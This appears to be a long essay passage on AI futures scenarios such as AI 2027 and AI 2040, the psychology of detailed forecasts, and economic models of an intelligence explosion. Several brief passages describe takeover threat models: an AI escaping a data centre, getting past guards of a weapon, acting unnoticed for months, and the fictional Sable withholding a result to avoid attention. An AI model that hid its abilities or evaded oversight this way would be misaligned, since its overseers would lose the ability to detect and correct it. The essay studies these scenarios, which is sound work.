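A government might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, because retraining has worked with earlier technologies. Someone writing a story about this plan has to say which jobs those people move into. If the AI can do all office work, they might try manual work, and then the writer has to decide how long the automated researchers will take to build good robots. A gap in the plan to "win the race" against China appears sooner. If the United States reaches advanced AI a year ahead, the writer has to say what it does with that year.

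Another of the project's examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between continuing with an AI it doesn't trust and risking its two-month lead over a rival, and the project doubts that such a law would make much difference there. It concedes that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would pick another scenario, in which the law might work well. So a policy can fail the test because it is bad or because the tester has the wrong future in mind. The project thinks the exercise would at least make people argue about which future is more likely. It treats a convincing story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, and doesn't claim that passing the test makes a policy good.

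In July 2026, the AI Futures Project applied this test to its own advice. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan for a slowdown as a year-by-year story, which the project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the story's rules are that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

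These rules limit the plan. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips and assumes China hides the rest. A secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, so the two countries can't just pause for fifty years. The pause also creates a new danger because companies would keep building data centres during it, as Kokotajlo explains in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If the agreement then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing power, and any explosion would go faster. The plan therefore calls for destroying the new data centres if the agreement fails.

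The story assumes that the United States behaves well, so it tests the plan against foreign rivals but hardly at all against American politics. A commenter under the announcement objected that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies, which voters might like. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that anything like the plan will happen at 5–20%.

### One scenario or several

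Strategists wrote imagined futures long before anyone applied them to AI, and they usually wrote more than one. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn worked at RAND, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so Kahn made up sequences of events that might start one and called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film-making. He wrote many because planners who prepared only for a surprise attack might be helpless in a crisis that grew out of an accident or a smaller war.

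Pierre Wack brought a similar practice to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, his group gave managers several accounts of the oil market, including some in which the producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. When prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had at least considered the possibility. Wack later warned that managers who see a low, a middle and a high scenario will treat the middle one as the forecast. He preferred one scenario without surprises, with its weak points spelled out, and two others that differed from it in kind.

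Governments and research groups now write scenario sets like these about AI. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out British government action so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. *The future of AI*, from the European research group CFG, has five scenarios that range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, so people should use scenarios to look for strategies that work in several futures.

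If five scenarios run from slump to explosion, one of them will probably look about right afterwards, and nobody has had to say which they believed. Kokotajlo's single forecast avoids this weakness because critics can check it against what happens. But it is a poor basis for planning if people hear only that one story. A government that prepared for *AI 2027* would watch a few American companies and expect the crisis to last months. It might be poorly prepared for an explosion that needed new chip factories and took years, which Forethought considers a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project names excessive attachment to one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of its method.

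The project responds by adding branches. It wrote a second ending for *AI 2027* and offered $2,500 for any good rival scenario. The contest drew about fifteen entries, mostly weak, which isn't very surprising, since $2,500 would pay for only a small part of the work that went into the original. Kokotajlo also judged entries by how plausible he found them. He marked one down because everything in it stays normal until a superintelligence hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over, a plot close to that of the older stories.

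The project's own branches also do little to show other ways an intelligence explosion might begin. The two endings of *AI 2027* separate only in October 2027, after AI has taken over the research. *AI 2040* starts from a similar timeline. The project's tabletop exercise, which takes 8 to 14 people about four hours, begins in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers April the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end in superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. RAND has also run exercises, and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series set after human-level AI arrives.

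People can compare beginnings with a much quicker version of the method. Kokotajlo has held sessions in which everyone writes a scenario in three hours and tapes it to a wall, in order from fastest to slowest. Two people can then look for the first point at which their stories diverge, which tells them roughly when events will show who was right. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a version in which each person writes five stages from the present to superintelligence. The others then say when they would expect superintelligence if the story had come true up to a given stage. Even someone who finds the whole story far-fetched can answer that, and the answer shows which early events would change their mind.

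## The view that detailed stories distort judgement

Each step a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less probable, yet readers often find the longer story easier to believe. Critics of intelligence explosion scenarios base their case on this mismatch. If they are right, the causes, motives and dates that Kokotajlo's team worked into *AI 2027* made it less likely to come true but more convincing to readers. Nobody disputes the effect on probability, which is arithmetic, but psychologists have argued for more than forty years about the effect on readers.

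### What each added step costs

For any two events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future in which both happen is also one in which A happens. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a story about a company automating its research has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 35%. A reader who checks the story one step at a time will find each step likely and see no obvious place to object, even though the story as a whole will probably not come true.

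These low figures apply only to the exact sequence. The storytellers know this, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Sable on their website, so the arithmetic alone doesn't refute anyone. The arithmetic matters if readers become more confident than the story justifies.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence that detailed stories distort judgement comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic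 relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second estimate should have been lower, but it was more than three times as high.

The table gives this result and two similar ones. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause added |
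|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think a cause has this effect because people find it easier to judge how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred than to judge the chance of both. The answer to the easier question is higher and pulls up their estimate. Adding a motive has the same effect. In another test, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought it likelier than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking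 to the police, 50% thought it likelier than drug addiction.

Stories about an intelligence explosion consist largely of causes and motives. OpenBrain trains its AI to do research because a rival is close behind, and Sable withholds a proof because it would attract attention. If the experiments are a good guide, each reason given makes the next event more convincing.

Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, which is all that some of the storytellers claim. They objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They also understood why people like detail. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though it is less likely to be right. Similarly, *AI 2027* gives readers much more to act on than a bare statement that AI may soon speed up its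 own development, but is less likely to be right.

The Istanbul result shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent but not which group was wrong, which limits its value as evidence against stories. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and those who saw the bare version may not have thought of Poland. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for an invasion followed by a break in relations, the right correction was to raise the estimate for any break in relations to at least 0.47%. In that case, the detailed version had informed people as well as misled them. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried after reading about Sable may have been misled by the detail or may have learned about a danger they had overlooked.

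### Whether people misread the question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a more basic objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). He argued that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory, and that researchers had misjudged them by ignoring distinctions such as the one between a single case and a frequency. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that people reasonably give everyday meanings to words that the experimenters meant mathematically.

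Much of the argument concerned Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. But the experimenters joined the two descriptions with "and", which is ambiguous in English. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is also inviting colleagues who aren't friends. Likewise, a person who takes "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group isn't mistaken in giving it a larger number than "bank tellers".

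Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman eventually tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked different groups how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. When people saw only one description, they estimated 21 bank tellers, 30 "bank tellers and feminists", and 22 when the second description used the clearer phrase "and are", as Hertwig had predicted. When people first had to rank the description among five others, the estimates were 14, 26 and 23. The clearer wording no longer removed the effect, as Kahneman had predicted, and the two men still disagreed at the end.

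Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated part of the experiment with 1,032 people. For Linda, the average estimates were about 10 for bank tellers, 19 for the "and" wording and 20 for the clearer "and are" wording, so the clearer wording made no difference. But the effect did not appear for James, an artistic dropout. People estimated 18 Republicans and about 15 Republican artists, which is the logical order.

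The word "and" probably doesn't explain the Linda result, but that result doesn't carry over to every example. Linda is a poor model for a story about the future, because the added detail fits her personality and doesn't cause anything. The wording objection is stronger against the Poland question, which joined its two events with "and". It can't explain the results for the flood, where students read about an earthquake "causing" the flood, or for the murder to silence a witness. The flood and murder questions are the closest experiments to AI scenarios, and both date from the early 1980s.

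The conditions under which people judge also affect how often they make the mistake. Charness, Karni and Levin found in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that far fewer people made it when they could earn a little money for a right answer. The rate also dropped dramatically when people could talk the question over, especially in groups of three. Payment doesn't always help. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 65% of people chose the worse of two bets on a die even with real money at stake. Discussion seems the more promising remedy for scenarios. The draft of *AI 2027* went to many people for comment, but most readers of the published version will have read it alone.

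Tversky and Kahneman also found a remedy that doesn't require people to discuss the problem. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made that error. When students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%. A scenario writer could ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many a company automates its research, and in how many of those a foreign government then steals the model. That would work only if readers considered both questions, and a story normally presents only the full sequence of events.

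### Imagining an event, and getting absorbed in a story

A second group of experiments suggests that just imagining an event makes it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two of them. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined a victory for either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of how many games the team would win. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well had no additional effect, so Carroll concluded that the event seemed more likely because it was easier to imagine.

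Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested whether this could change what people do. In one experiment, researchers went door to door in an Arizona city, describing the benefits of cable television to some residents and asking others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of those who only heard the description later subscribed, compared with about 47% of those who imagined the benefits.

These exercises took a few minutes, while a reader may spend hours with a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied what happens when people become absorbed in a story, which they called transportation. Their main story described a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more absorption on a questionnaire afterwards held more beliefs that fitted the story, for example about how often such attacks happen, and noticed fewer false notes in the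 text. People who already worry about violence might get more absorbed in such a story, so the absorption may not have caused the beliefs. But in the last of four experiments, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that reduced their absorption, and those readers' beliefs fitted the story less well.

Green and Brock found that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect on readers. Gwern calls the Clippy story fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that theirs isn't a prediction. These labels are honest, and critics should take them into account, but they may do little to limit a story's effect on readers who get absorbed in it.

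The average effect of stories is modest, though. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined the results of many experiments and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading or watching a narrative and holding beliefs that agree with it. That correlation explains about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. This suggests that a good scenario changes its readers' beliefs only slightly, but even a small change can matter when thousands of people, some of them in government, read the same scenario.

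### Yudkowsky's own warnings

*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is one of the clearest statements of the critics' case. In it, Yudkowsky warned of the conjunction fallacy a year before he published the protein story. The post opens with a line from *The Mikado*, in which a courtier defends a lie as "merely corroborative detail" meant to make a bare tale more realistic. It also cites an experiment in which 68% of people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers alone. Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel each extra detail as a burden that makes a story less probable.

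In his companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he describes the Poland experiment and then asks readers about their favourite futurist: "How many details do they tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions?" An Alignment Forum page also titled *Burdensome Details* adds that each detail in a theory needs enough evidence to pin it down, but a theory that leaves a detail open can add up all the possibilities. For example, "AI will come to do most AI research" covers every company, country and year in which that might happen, including the single case described by "OpenBrain will do it in 2027".

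In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky complained that whenever he raised advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but their thinking started from the films and adjusted from there. He argued that even a careful science fiction writer isn't analysing the future, because a story can't contain a probability distribution. He illustrated this with a mock adventure in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. The AI Futures Project ran into the same problem with its awkward "38% probability" and moved its doubts into footnotes.

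Yudkowsky marked the protein story as an illustration, and the 2008 book that contained it also had a separate chapter by him on biases in judging global risks, which discussed the conjunction fallacy, so he wasn't simply being inconsistent. But his warning about films applies to his own story once other people start using it. Bensinger hoped in 2013 that such a story would replace the scenario readers usually imagined. If it had, readers would have adjusted from a new starting point that was better informed than *The Terminator* but was still only one of many possible paths.

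### Many routes to the same end

The usual reply is that critics are multiplying the wrong probabilities, because the storytellers' main claim is only that some route leads to an intelligence explosion, or to an AI taking control. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one would work would be about 64%.

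That calculation is valid only if the routes are independent, and they aren't. Suppose all twenty depend on the same condition, such as an AI being able to act for months without anyone noticing, and that this condition has a 10% chance of holding. If it holds, each route has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10%. Listing more routes may therefore add very little, and it helps much more to show that the routes would fail for different reasons.

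Tversky and Kahneman's findings partly support the reply. They warned that scenarios make people overestimate the chance of outcomes that require a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Readers will therefore probably overestimate the chance of an AI takeover after reading a step-by-step story about it. But a company's safety plan is also a series of steps, and it can fail in many ways that nobody has written a story about. Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of one particular disaster and underestimate the chance of disaster in general. They may also overestimate the chance of a particular hopeful scenario.

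A diagram of the routes can help with this. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks a fast and catastrophic takeoff into six conditions. A superintelligent system must exist. It must already know enough to cause a catastrophe, or learn it quickly. It must turn that knowledge into control quickly, have enough of both to do great damage, and then misuse them quickly. Because the system can either start with the knowledge or acquire it, there is more than one path to catastrophe. On one path, a dangerous machine or weapon already exists and the AI only has to get past its guards. On another, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can experiment fast. On a third, it must invent something physical.

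Luuk thinks the physical path can't be fast, because a cleverer experimenter chooses better experiments but still has to wait for the results. In Luuk's simulations, even a searcher that always made the best available choice needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, against 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that difference follows from the assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one, and the simulations don't measure how slow real tests would be. The protein story follows the physical path, so it fails if Luuk is right, but the other two paths remain open. Luuk gives no probabilities for the three paths, but a reader can see which objection applies to each.

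### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Yudkowsky has also warned about the opposite mistake. In 2016 he described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many steps that an outcome requires, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

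One outcome doesn't prove that a 2% estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky's explanation of how such estimates go wrong is persuasive. People tend to judge each stage from where they stand now, instead of imagining a world in which all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived three stages that seemed likely to eliminate him is probably stronger than everyone thought, so his chances at the fourth are better than even. Similarly, if AI systems had already made research ten times faster, people who had doubted this was possible would have been wrong about something, and should expect the next step to be easier than they had thought.

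People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and the effect of this caution compounds over many steps. If each of ten steps really has a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 60% chance, but someone who cautiously gives each step 80% will get 11%. A critic may also treat a step as necessary when there are ways around it, as with the physical experiments in Luuk's third path.

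None of this justifies giving every step a high probability. People who give each step 95% are claiming that they will be wrong only once in twenty. When Jonny graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, just over half of the claims were completely right, or 80% if the partly right and ambiguous ones count too, which gives a rough idea of how well a good forecaster can do. Those claims weren't steps in a single chain, and they covered a calmer period than an intelligence explosion would be. Still, even at 80%, a story made of ten such steps would probably contain some mistakes. The multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason to ask critics where each of their numbers came from, and storytellers should have to explain theirs too.

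### Risks that people cannot picture

The experiments on imagination also support the storytellers in one respect. If people think an event is likelier when they can easily picture it, they will tend to underrate events they can't picture. Kitzmann and Mistele's textbook chapter on this tendency, *The Availability Heuristic*, cites a 1962 study of flood protection by the geographer Robert Kates. He found that managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. He thought their inability to imagine a flood unlike any that had already happened was a major obstacle to protecting people.

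No one has lived through an intelligence explosion, so this problem should be worse for AI than for floods. Readers may imagine AI doing only the kinds of things that have been in the news, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and a detailed story can help them imagine more. The worry it adds might be an improvement for someone who had never thought about the possibility, but someone who has already read a dozen such stories could easily finish another with too high an estimate of the risk.

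Asking readers to imagine many scenarios might not even persuade them. Kitzmann and Mistele also describe an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because finding that many had been hard. Similarly, readers asked to think up twenty ways for an AI to take over might get stuck after six and become less worried. The difficulty of thinking up examples would be as poor a reason to change their minds as the vividness of a description.

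Kates's managers could check their intuitions against flood records, but there are no such records for intelligence explosions, so it is very hard to tell whether a reader's estimate was too low before the story or too high after it.

### Experiments about AI

Some critics worry less about whether these stories distort people's probability estimates than about the attention they take from other problems. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distract people from harms that AI is doing now, including lost jobs, surveillance, and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. On this account, money and political attention go to speculative dangers, the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. El Louadi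 asserts these effects but doesn't test them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did test one of them. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were considerably more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

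This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry and that talk of catastrophe uses it up, but it doesn't cover the rest of El Louadi's argument. Parliamentary committees have limited hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so officials and funders might have to neglect one problem to work on another even if they care about both. Hoes and Gilardi also used headlines, which have no plot and don't absorb readers for an hour as a story can.

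No published experiment seems to have tested how a story about the beginning of an intelligence explosion affects its readers, or compared one with a plain argument for the same conclusion. The critics are extrapolating from experiments on other subjects, namely Poland, Linda, cable television and a murder in a mall. A direct test would be fairly cheap. One group could read a shortened *AI 2027*, another could read Chan and colleagues' argument, which has no plot, and a third could read neither. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion by some date, and the first group would also estimate the chance of one that began as in the story. Researchers could learn something without knowing the true probability. If readers of the story gave its particular beginning a higher chance than the third group gave to an intelligence explosion of any kind, the two sets of estimates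 couldn't both be right. If those readers, asked both questions side by side, still rated the particular beginning as more probable than any intelligence explosion at all, they would be making the mistake that the critics describe.

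## What growth models say about the first stages

Economists and AI researchers have written several mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, mostly by adapting models of how research drives economic growth. Unlike a story, an equation has no characters or motives to carry readers along, and its assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. If these models agreed about the first stages, and if people could measure their inputs, they might justify the kind of confidence that a story can't.

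### A model with one unknown

The simplest model describes a company that has already automated all of its AI research and gets no new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates how these two effects compete with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it will take them three months, and progress is slowing down. If it needs only three, it will take them a month and a half, and progress is speeding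 up. If every doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

In symbols, let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research work AI can do on the fixed set of chips, and let E be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

S ∝ E^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, and the workforce for each doubling is twice as large as for the last. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workforce gives the time:

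time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
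| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |

With r = 2, the infinite series of doublings ends after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) months, or about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth to happen. The model must stop matching reality some time before month 41. With r = 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate, and with r = 0.7 it keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

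When r is near 1, a small error in it can change whether the series of doublings ever ends. The series ends after about 16 years if r is 1.1, but if r is 0.9 it never ends, and the tenth doubling alone takes two years. Early on, the difference is small: the first three doublings take 34 months in the first case and 39 in the second. Software progress is hard to define, so anyone measuring it could easily miss that gap.

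The length of the first doubling matters as much as r in the early stages, because every other time in the model scales with it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. With a first doubling of one month and r = 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year before the slowdown became severe. Forethought very roughly equates this to a year of recent progress in leading AI systems, from software, chips and spending combined. So even if progress later slowed sharply, there might first be a year of change at the recent pace, starting from AI that could already do all AI research.

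### Measuring r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought cites a study in which the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, used here to measure research effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable.

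More careful estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI, cover narrower fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, which is the closest of these to current AI. It then raises its estimate of r, because measures of training efficiency miss some of what software research achieves. Methods that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities may be worth more than doing old tasks with less compute. Each of these two effects might double r. Forethought's best guess is therefore that r was about 1 to 4 under the conditions at the time, and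 would be about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing.

This second range applies to an explosion driven by software alone, and it allows very different outcomes. In the simple model with a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take a little over three years if r is 2 and about a thousand years if r is 0.5. Forethought's even odds on software alone are reasonable when the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, but they give little support to a story that depends on r being well above 1.

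Better data on the leading AI companies would help, but the method is hard to apply to them because it assumes that research effort and software have both been growing steadily for some time, and AI has been in a boom. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, cite one attempt at a direct calculation, which put r between 1.2 and 1.8. They prefer the more conservative range of 0.83 to 1.3, which comes from chess and computer vision. They also point out that r might be higher for AI researchers than estimates based on human research. When a field of human research expands quickly, the average newcomer may be less able than the people already there, whereas the thousandth copy of an AI is as good as the first.

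Even a perfect measurement of r today wouldn't give its value for the whole process, because r must eventually fall to zero. A fixed set of chips can't support unlimited ability. An explosion could therefore begin with r above 1 and stop when r drops below 1. Forethought sees no reason why the limit on ability should lie just above the level of the first AI that can automate research, since human ability varies widely and AI training uses much more computation than a human brain does during childhood.

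### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

All of these estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from being able to run more experiments. Each new scale of computing may also have brought its own easy discoveries, since an algorithm that works only in very large models is hard to find before anyone can build such models. With a fixed set of chips, these easy discoveries would run out.

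Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

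Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this by using data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company responds by using σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and a software explosion is possible if r is above 1. When σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, a fixed team of humans could have started one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

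The ceiling can still be high. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important. An unlimited number of researchers could at most double the research effort if σ = 0.5, but could multiply it by up to 16 if σ = 0.8. A bottleneck with σ = 0.8 would therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a jump large enough to surprise people outside the company.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at about 2.6, which suggests that researchers and chips are good substitutes.

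They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending from staff to computing, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

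The second version also removes the advantage of running GPT-3 on a laptop. With better algorithms, old experiments need fewer chips, but the leading models use those algorithms too, so an experiment at the leading scale needs as many chips as before. The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough to improve the best systems. If AI researchers became much better than humans at drawing conclusions from small experiments, a shortage of chips would limit progress less, even in the second version.

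The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. They say it indicated substitutes in every check they ran, but it fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they changed how they calculated the price of computing, and the margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

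### Automating more than software research

A real company would keep buying chips, and AI would be doing other work in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which better software speeds up chip research, better chips speed up software research, and higher output pays for more of both. They write f for the share of tasks in a sector that AI can do. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that in the model it reaches infinity at a finite date, if

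f(goods) + r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) + r(other) × f(other) ÷ α > 1

Here "goods" is ordinary production, "other" is all research outside software and chips, and α is the share of production income that goes to labour, about 0.6. Each research term measures how strongly automation in that field feeds back into growth. The first term has no r because its feedback comes from investment. Machines produce goods, and people can use some of the proceeds to buy more machines, whereas higher output doesn't produce more workers.

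Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other research, which gives

f(goods) + f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(other) > 1

Chip research matters so much because, over the past half-century, computing power improved enormously for each doubling of research effort. If AI automated only software research, it would have to do all of it just to reach the threshold, while automating 20% of chip research alone would be enough. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would double the long-run growth rate and 13% would be enough for an explosion. So most of the automation needed for an explosion could already be in place when the long-run growth rate had only doubled.

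The published version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), includes a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. Growth becomes infinite within six years. The extra 5% matters because the terms in the January condition then add up to about 1.16, even with r for software at the low estimate of 0.83. An explosion that software couldn't sustain alone might therefore need only a little automation in other sectors.

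The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on a generous assumption. The January version assumes that tasks can substitute for each other well enough that explosive progress in some makes up for slow progress in others. But if AI designs chips brilliantly and can't do the physical experiments that chip design requires, the experiments will limit progress. Davidson and colleagues set such bottlenecks aside in January, and the published version finds that they don't overturn the result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. Nobody knows how fast it would spread. The value for chip research may also be out of date, because some parts of a chip are already so small that physics may soon stop engineers from shrinking them further.

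An economy that has crossed the threshold can also spend centuries on an explosive path before growth changes enough for anyone to notice. Davidson and colleagues observe that today's growth of about 2% a year is itself part of an accelerating trend over the whole of human history.

### The time for one round

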